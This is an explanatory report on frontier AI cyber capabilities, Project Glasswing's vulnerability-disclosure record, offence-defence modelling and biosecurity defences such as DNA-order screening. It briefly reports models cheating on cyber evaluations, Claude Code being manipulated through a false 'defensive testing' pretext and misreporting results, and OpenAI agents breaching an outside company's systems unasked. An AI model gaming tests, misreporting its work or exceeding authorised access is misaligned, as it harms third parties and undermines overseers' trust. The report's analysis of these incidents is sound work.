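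This result encouraged the view that Anthropic had withheld a model no more dangerous than one OpenAI had launched. Epoch AI attributed part of the confusion to Mythos Preview having two versions. The early one was close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners was stronger. Several of the tests used to compare the models were also too easy to show a difference between them. Ten attempts on AISI's range are too few to tell a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60%. The harder exploit tests are better evidence for Mythos Preview's lead.

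AISI also tracks how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. The margin is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

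The ranges are easier than real networks because the model starts with access already gained, nobody is defending the network, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI limits how much text a model may process, and performance on the ranges was still rising when the model reached the limit.

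Test scores can also mislead because models sometimes cheat. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut has not necessarily shown the skill the test is meant to measure, so someone has to check how the model got its score.

The September models did better again. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its cyber tests. OpenAI had the security company Irregular test GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 86 out of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the tests, Astra found and exploited several zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's makers do not yet know about, including one in a widely used database system.

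In Irregular's simulations of multi-stage attacks, Astra succeeded 59% of the time, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on the same benchmark in June. But Astra solved none of the challenges that Irregular graded "Elite" and did not succeed against any fully hardened target, meaning a system with all its defences in place. It also hardly improved at evading detection, scoring 52% compared with 51% for the previous model.

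OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

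The conclusions may differ partly because of the methods. Irregular scored the model on set challenges, while OpenAI's experts led the tests of the browser and operating system, and the announcement does not specify how much the experts contributed. OpenAI's examples are good evidence that Astra can break some strong defences, but weaker evidence that it could do so reliably for a user who knows little about security.

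Almost all of these tests measure the model alone, and there is no published cyberattack equivalent of the biology trial with novices. The closest evidence in Anthropic's report is an anecdote about engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Engineers at an AI company are not typical novices. This gap in the evidence matters less than it would in biology, because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself without having to explain each step to a beginner.

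### Do the warnings double as advertising?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. A sceptic quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". The complaint was partly that outsiders could not test the model, and that it was unclear under what conditions it had found the flaws and how much humans had helped.

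The speed of the later release added to the suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Either the company had improved its safeguards quickly, or its first judgement had been too cautious.

Anthropic could not publish most of its evidence in April because more than 99% of the flaws had not yet been patched. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some of the unpublished reports. Once a flaw is patched and Anthropic releases the report, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had the report in April. This guards against inventing results later, but it does not show how typical the chosen examples are.

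Independent testing is a better answer to the charge of exaggeration. AISI, which had no product to sell, found a clear improvement. Epoch AI investigated the charge and found that the jump in exploitation was real. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom critics had accused of alarmism, put the question at "50/50". His defence of the claims began with what the less impressive benchmarks leave out.

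The possibility that a company is marketing its model is a reason to distrust its choice of examples but not to dismiss the danger, since advertising can be true. Outside tests support what Anthropic said about writing exploits, but give less support to the idea of a leap in finding flaws.

### What attackers have done

In November 2025 Anthropic described what it believed was the first large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and split the work into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that humans stepped in for a handful of important decisions.

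The attackers got into only a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. People therefore had to check its results, which was an obstacle to full automation. But Claude did enough of the work for a small team to target many organisations at once, and it was much weaker than the models of 2026.

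A year later, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described a system that needed no such help. Google's threat researchers said the system's tools succeeded on their own but left plenty of traces for investigators. The attackers had given up stealth for speed. This fits Irregular's results for Astra, which had become much better at breaking in but no better at hiding.

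Attackers using AI moved quickly in other cases too. In September an attacker looking for money used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of login details in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). The security company TrendAI analysed a campaign against Japan in which attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a hacking tool with 44 agents (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). Microsoft then linked the tool to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruders reached subscriber records and planted hidden means of control on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026), too fast for a security team that takes an hour to answer an alarm.

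Some attacks don't require a new flaw. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's national cybersecurity agency warned of AI-assisted attackers who abuse companies' trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments. Patching software may do little against this kind of fraud.

At least one break-in has also happened without a human attacker. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents taking the ExploitGym test had compromised an outside company's systems without being asked to, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. The accident is in one way better evidence of ability than a test, because the systems were real.

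The fullest public count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that tracks reported attacks in which someone used AI or probably did. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since January 2023, including 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. In most of them AI only assisted a human, for example by writing code. But the share in which AI did attack work itself, either alone or with some human direction, rose from zero in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026.

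These numbers count published reports, so they would rise if companies looked harder for AI or became keener to mention it. The site grades only 146 of the cases as confirmed, and only 57 have two or more independent publishers. It also lists 25 attacks that AI ran on its own, although Google had described its case as the first fully automated one, so people evidently define "fully automated" differently. The growth is large enough that some of it is probably real. Measuring uplift would require knowing how many of these attacks would have happened without AI, given more people or more time, and that is unknown.

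### What governments have told organisations to do

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, jointly warned organisations about AI and cyberattacks. In December the FBI warned that hackers were already using AI agents to automate attacks on governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

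After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended ordinary security measures: regular updates, access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging. These address the weaknesses that tests and real cases have exposed. Updates remove the known flaws that models exploit most easily, and access controls make it harder for attackers to move from one computer to the next. Logs help against attackers who work fast but leave many traces, if a person or program reads them in time.

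## Does giving cyber defenders a head start make systems safer?

Early access to powerful models has made some systems safer. Companies that control their own software have used it to find and fix flaws much faster than before. It has helped less with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By November 2026, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Nobody knows how many owners have installed those patches, and machines without them still have the flaws.

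### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

AI models have made it easy to find possible flaws, but many of these are unconfirmed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "candidate" for any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces and no one has yet checked.

The next step is triage. Someone reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real security flaw and how serious it is, and checks whether a fix already exists. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to do this for its findings in open-source software, and says triage limits the pace of the process.

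The finder then tells the software's maintainers in private. By convention, the finder publishes the flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. The 90-day limit puts pressure on slow maintainers, and the 45 days give users time to update.

The maintainers write, test and release a patch. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch. Most of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported did not have one, so the typical wait must be longer.

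Finally, the owner of each affected system has to install the patch. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may first have to test the patch with old equipment and find a time to switch the equipment off. Some owners also have to wait for another company. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, open-source security software that billions of devices use, and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. WolfSSL's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but many device makers have to build the fix into their products before customers can install it.

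### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attack and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides invest more, the extra investment may help attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model of software flaws is simple. A system has N vulnerabilities. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's is enough to find D, and each side finds a random selection. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

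A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect about 9 usable ones, because the two sides will rarely find the same flaw. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. The number falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. Finding more flaws therefore helps the attacker until each side has found half of them, and helps the defender after that.

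A head start could let defenders skip the dangerous middle of this curve. If they find 90 flaws before attackers find 50, the attackers can expect 5 usable flaws instead of 25.

The model assumes that no new flaws appear and that each side finds flaws independently of the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the general pattern held when they made reasonable changes to the model, such as having each extra unit of effort find fewer flaws. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated discovery was unclear, but they expected it to favour defence in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

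But the model treats finding a flaw as the same thing as fixing it. Suppose instead that defenders fix only a fraction r of the flaws they find. The attacker's expected number of usable flaws becomes

A × (1 − r × D / N).

If r is less than one half, there is no turning point, and more searching by both sides always gives attackers more usable flaws. With r at 12%, roughly the share of open-source flaws reported by Anthropic that have a patch, attackers can expect 47 usable flaws when each side finds 50 of the 100, and 88 when each side finds them all. r can rise as maintainers catch up, so today's figure does not mean that defence will fail, but defenders need to get better at fixing flaws as well as finding them.

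*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, makes the related objection that companies will benefit from the later advantage for defence only if they invest in it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, because the aim is to push it towards defence either way. The more practical question is which step in the repair process holds defenders back.

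### How much protection a head start buys

The head start has to last long enough for owners to install the patch. Imagine that defenders find a flaw on day 0 and have a patch ready on day 30. From then on, half of the remaining unpatched systems install it every 30 days. The share of systems still exposed on day t is

(1/2)^((t − 30) / 30).

If attackers can first find and exploit the flaw on day 90, after two rounds of installation, 25% of systems are exposed. If they can first do so on day 210, after six rounds, about 1.6% are exposed.

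Some systems never get the patch, because their owners don't know they have the software or because the manufacturer has gone out of business. If 10% of systems are never patched, the results are much worse.

| | Exposed on day 90 | Exposed on day 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Every owner installs the patch eventually | 25% | 1.6% |
| 10% of systems never get the patch | 33% | 11% |

Four more months of head start cut exposure by a factor of 16 in the first case and about three in the second. In the second case, no head start, however long, could bring exposure below 10%, so criminals who will attack anyone could still find plenty of victims.

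The benefit of a head start also depends on how quickly owners install patches. Faster installation can reduce exposure more than faster repair. If every owner eventually installs the patch, releasing it ten days earlier reduces the share of systems still exposed on day 90 from 25% to 20%. Halving the installation time instead, so that half the remaining systems install the patch every 15 days, reduces that share to about 6%.

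### Project Glasswing's record

Anthropic founded Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. About 50 partners received Mythos Preview, starting with organisations that build and maintain software that many others depend on, because one repair there can protect many people. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, some of them abroad, and estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

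Most of the first partners each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month, and together they found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind popular websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

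Mozilla's result is the best evidence that early access can work, because the flaws were fixed in a product that can update itself. The total of 10,000 flaws is harder to interpret because Anthropic has not said how many the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, a German analysis of the project, that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, not the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software.

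Anthropic does that work separately, by scanning open-source projects itself and reporting what it finds. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

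Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of them may be false alarms. The other 1,862 came through the outside firms. The firms had also confirmed more than 4,000 findings that Anthropic had not yet reported to maintainers, although some of these were already known from other reports. Anthropic blames a lack of capacity for the backlog.

In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) wrote that 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported had been patched as of 22 May, or 6%. By November the share had risen to 12%.

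In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because many flaws were still early in their 90-day window, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had too much to do. The window has since passed for the flaws Anthropic had reported by then. Even if all 629 patches in November were for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them after more than five months. Unannounced fixes may raise the true figure, but a slow start doesn't explain a delay this large.

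### The argument over the numbers

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, which discusses the May figures, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, since they would help attackers, but that reason weakens once a patch has been out for some time.

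The most detailed criticism comes from VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 findings with the 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and calls the result "a staggering failure".

This comparison is unfair because most of the 37,966 are unchecked candidates that nobody has sent to a maintainer, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. Cornelißen likewise concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism is valid and part goes beyond what Anthropic's figures support.

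VulnCheck is more convincing when it questions whether Anthropic's own figures agree. It counted only 15 new fixes in the ledger between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic's headline count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noticed in September that the headline count was about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Anthropic adds to the ledger in large, infrequent batches, which may explain some of the gap. Until someone explains the rest, accepting the figure of 629 requires trusting Anthropic.

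Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real. It counts a flaw as real even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it because it poses little danger. VulnCheck doubts the figure because the ledger also contains more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, but a duplicate can still be real by Anthropic's definition. The figure therefore measures how often the model found a genuine bug, not how often the report was useful. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable guide to the project's impact.

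Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. By May, reviewers, mostly from the outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them. Both results suggest that the model often exaggerates the severity of flaws in open-source projects, although it did much better in Anthropic's earlier check of 198 reports. When there are more flaws than people to fix them, exaggerated ratings may lead maintainers to work on the wrong ones first.

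VulnCheck thinks the duplicates are flaws that other people found while Anthropic's reports were pending. If so, people searching separately often find the same flaws, which favours defence in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But attackers with similar tools would then probably find many of the flaws that are still unpatched.

### The load on maintainers

Maintainers were already receiving a flood of poor reports written with AI before Glasswing began. Several told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow its reporting because they needed more time to design patches. Slower reporting gives maintainers time to do the work properly, but it uses up defenders' head start.

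In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that sends more of its findings directly to open-source maintainers. Maintainers don't have to wait for an outside firm to check the findings, but they have to do the checking themselves. One project that has received reports is curl, the data-transfer tool whose maintainer had been unimpressed by Mythos Preview. According to VulnCheck, of 34 published reports, the project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may benefit more from the service.

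Vulnerabilities are easier to fix in a company's own code than in open-source software. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's explanation is that companies can fix their own code directly, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a private disclosure process. The result also suggests that defenders don't always need the most restricted model, since Opus 4.7 was available to the public.

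Models can both find flaws and write patches, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for both. A maintainer still has to check that a patch works and breaks nothing else. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports. At this point, paying for more people to review and test patches would probably protect more systems than paying for more scans.

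### Patches that help attackers

Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw and work out how to attack systems that still run the old version. With open-source software, the patch is usually visible to anyone who reads the code.

Writing an exploit for a publicly known vulnerability used to take skill and often a lot of time. In Anthropic's testing, a Mythos model wrote one for a flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes, Axios reported in June. This is one case, and in other tests the models failed to exploit most of the known flaws they received. But it suggests that an organisation can no longer count on a few weeks to install an important update.

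A head start also gives defenders less protection if attackers already have a model that can turn a patch into an exploit within an hour. In the example above, they could then exploit the flaw from day 30, when the patch comes out and every system is still exposed, instead of day 90. Half of the systems are still exposed on day 60. Keeping the technical details secret for another 45 days is less effective too, because attackers can use the model to work them out from the patch.

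Restricting the strongest models therefore helps defenders by making unknown flaws harder for attackers to find and giving owners more time to patch known ones. That extra time ends as soon as attackers get such a model. They could then exploit any known flaw an organisation has not yet patched.

Attackers have not made much use of Glasswing's findings so far. VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had helped to find, and knew of attacks using only two of them. It presents this as evidence that the danger is overstated. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had fixed the flaws in time, or if few attackers yet had the tools to exploit them. Comparing these flaws with similar ones that defenders found without early access would be a better test of whether the head start prevented attacks, but nobody has done this.

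### Patches that break things

An organisation that installs patches quickly has less time to test them. If one patch in 500 causes a serious failure, a company that installs 50 a month has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure that month. If the number of patches rises fivefold, as it did in the Palo Alto Networks release, the chance rises to about 39%, even if each patch is as reliable as before. If the company also tests them less carefully, the risk is higher still.

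The outages of November 2026 made this worry more concrete. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, but the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

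Only the NSA's outage is therefore evidence that hurried patching causes failures, and blaming AI for the whole series would be a mistake. The outage is still important because the NSA has far more security expertise than a hospital or a water company.

Organisations can reduce the risk by installing a patch on a few machines first and keeping a way to undo it. They can also rely less on any single patch by using ordinary measures such as access controls and secure settings, which keep some protection in place while they test an update and help systems that will never get one.

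### The US vulnerability clearinghouse

When many companies scan the same software with similar models, they waste effort and overwhelm maintainers with duplicate reports. The US government has tried to address this through section 2(d) of June's Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury was to consult the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks.

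The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate scanning so that participants don't duplicate each other's work, find and validate flaws, and coordinate the repair and distribution of patches, starting with the most urgent. Participation is voluntary.

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities from various industries, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). The law firm Wiley explains in a briefing, *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, that Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. It then passes the flaws on through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for disclosure.

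A clearinghouse for vulnerability reports could help with some of the problems in Glasswing's record. Luta Security, whose founder Katie Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities, argues that AI now produces reports far faster than people can check them and repair the flaws. If a clearinghouse checked reports before they reached maintainers, then sent the fixes to everyone affected, it could make many of those reports useful.

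Gold Eagle has less influence over the later steps. It coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It can tell a hospital which patch is most urgent, but the hospital still needs someone to install it. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, although they expected some help with deciding what to patch first.

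It also depends on companies being willing to share what they find. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that Gold Eagle can succeed only if industry trusts it. Companies may hesitate because a collection of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for spies, and at the launch the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run the system day to day. The NSA's involvement may also worry some companies, since the agency breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones.

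The government has publicly described Gold Eagle's functions but not its results. To judge whether it makes systems safer, outsiders would need to know how many flaws it has validated, how long maintainers then took to release patches, and how many systems remained exposed a month or two later.

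## Can defenders get a similar head start in biology?

Defenders can get only a partial head start in biology. Early access to AI models can help them check orders for synthetic DNA, spot outbreaks sooner and design vaccines faster. But most biological defences protect nobody until people have tested, made and delivered something physical, and AI speeds up those steps much less. The main exception is the software that checks DNA orders, which its makers can update much like any other program.

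### Why a vaccine is not a patch

Nobody can update human bodies remotely the way a software company updates its customers' machines. A vaccine maker has to test its product on people, manufacture the doses and get them to clinics, and then each person has to agree to the injection. Bodies also differ, so a dose that protects one person may do little for another.

Designing a vaccine can already be quick. In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. Regulators first authorised a vaccine of the same type in December, almost eleven months later. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time, so a model that produced a perfect design in an hour would have saved only a few days.

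Meanwhile, a contagious pathogen spreads without any further effort from the attacker. Suppose C people have caught it when health officials notice the outbreak, and the total doubles every T days. After another t days the total is

C × 2^(t/T),

as long as nothing slows the spread and most people can still catch the disease. If officials notice at 100 infections and the total doubles every 10 days, it reaches 102,400 after 100 days. Some malicious software also spreads by itself, but the owner of an infected computer can disconnect it, wipe it and restore the files from a backup.

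Defenders also have less to work on in advance. While they can fix flaws in code, they can't remove the weaknesses in the human body that a virus exploits, so they have to prepare for many possible diseases without knowing which will come.

### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists who need a gene often order the DNA from a company, which can check the order before making it. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, suppliers compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and review close matches. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. This defence works before anyone has made a weapon, and it adds little delay for most customers.

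AI protein design threatens this check because it can produce a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a quite different sequence. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington tried this on a computer with the plant poison ricin. They sent the redesigned sequences to four DNA companies for screening, and nearly all the sequences passed, as The Tech (2025) reports. A White House biosecurity official who saw their paper advised them not to distribute it.

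A larger group, including people from DNA suppliers and the developers of the screening software, then treated the problem much as security researchers treat a software flaw. They used open-source design tools to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Thousands got through the screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group wrote and distributed a fix before publishing the study in the journal Science. The fixed tools caught far more of the variants that seemed likely to work, though WBHM reports that they missed a small fraction.

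Two years passed between the first test and publication, compared with the usual 90 days in software. The group tested designs on a computer, and a design that looks right there may not work as a real protein. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggests that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to make a working protein that gets past the updated software.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests on the four patched tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. On one of the hardest tests, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 means sorting every sequence correctly and 0 means no better than chance. A supplier's protection therefore depends a good deal on which tool it uses.

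The researchers also limited access to their data. Anyone can read the methods and overall results of the 2026 study, but people who want the sequences, or the record of which ones each tool flagged, have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an organisation in Geneva. Anthropic similarly withholds details of unpatched flaws, but it expects to publish them once a patch is out. Data on dangerous proteins may stay sensitive for much longer.

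The fix was quick to distribute because it required changes to software at a limited number of companies, not to human bodies. But it may not keep working. Wittmann and colleagues warn that screening by similarity will fail if design tools become able to make working proteins that barely resemble known ones. Most tools can't do this yet. A better screening tool would predict what a protein does, and *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, where such predictions are easiest. Such a tool would need AI, but nobody yet has a version that suppliers could use.

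### Who has to screen

Screening protects little if an attacker can find a supplier that skips it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to check both orders and customers by 2030. They also want policies that keep attackers from working out which suppliers are lax.

Under a US policy issued on 5 November 2026, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and report suspicious orders. Suppliers mostly vouched for themselves under the previous framework. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, apart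 from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The policy also depends on NIST having enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the rules apply only to new machines, not to the many that laboratories already own (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by Science).

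Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole American market, but neither was law when NTI wrote in November. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA suppliers signed a letter asking for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have a commercial interest, since better screening makes it safer to sell a model with extensive knowledge of biology. But the suppliers would have to pay for screening, so self-interest is a less likely explanation for their support.

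Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and buyers in 2024. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) noted in January that the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, which binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

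### Noticing an outbreak sooner

If someone does release a pathogen, defenders can still limit the harm by detecting it early. Doctors may see only a few patients with ordinary symptoms at first. Testing sewage can give an earlier warning, because people shed traces of many viruses in their faeces, sometimes before they feel ill. A laboratory can sequence the genetic material in a sample within days. Sequencing all of that material, a method called metagenomics, can also reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

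In the earlier example, noticing the outbreak 20 days sooner means noticing it at 25 infections instead of 100. If a vaccine then takes 100 days, 25,600 people will have caught the disease by the time it is ready, instead of 102,400.

AI can help find an unusual sequence among the many harmless ones in a sample. It can also help design proteins that capture a pathogen so a detector can identify it, according to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*. But someone still has to collect the samples, and officials have to trust an alarm enough to act on it. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list metagenomics at the hospital bedside and a national "Biothreats Radar" among the country's achievements.

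### Vaccines and drugs

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, less than a third of the time it took for COVID-19.

AI can help developers choose better candidates, so they waste less time on ones that fail. The American government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI with simulation and laboratory tests to do this. Other scientists have designed proteins that stick to the surface of the influenza and COVID-19 viruses and might become treatments. But researchers running a trial still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond and for any side effects to appear.

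A head start is therefore most useful before an outbreak. Developers can test prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses, then adapt the closest one when a new virus appears. They can also test and stockpile drugs that work against many viruses. This preparation takes years, and some of it may be wasted if the next threat comes from a family nobody prepared for.

### Masks and clean air

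Some defences work against an airborne disease that nobody has identified yet. Air filters and good masks filter out particles whatever virus those particles carry. Ventilation dilutes the particles, and ultraviolet lamps can kill germs in the air. These measures have the same advantage as access controls in computing, which limit the damage from a flaw nobody has found.

Growth in the formula above depends on t/T, so doubling the doubling time, T, has the same effect as halving the wait for a vaccine, t. If masks and clean air lengthened the doubling time from 10 days to 20, the outbreak would reach 3,200 infections after 100 days instead of 102,400.

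A government with a stockpile of masks can hand them out within days, rather than waiting what may be months for factories to catch up, as many had to in 2020. Improving the air in a country's buildings would take years. AI can help decide which buildings to improve first, but it adds less here than to any of the other defences because the work is mostly buying and installing equipment.

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* that countries should prepare in ways that also discourage attacks, because an attacker has less to gain from an outbreak that a country can quickly contain. This should work better on a government that weighs what it could gain and lose than on a sect like Aum Shinrikyo.

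### Giving AI tools to biodefence researchers

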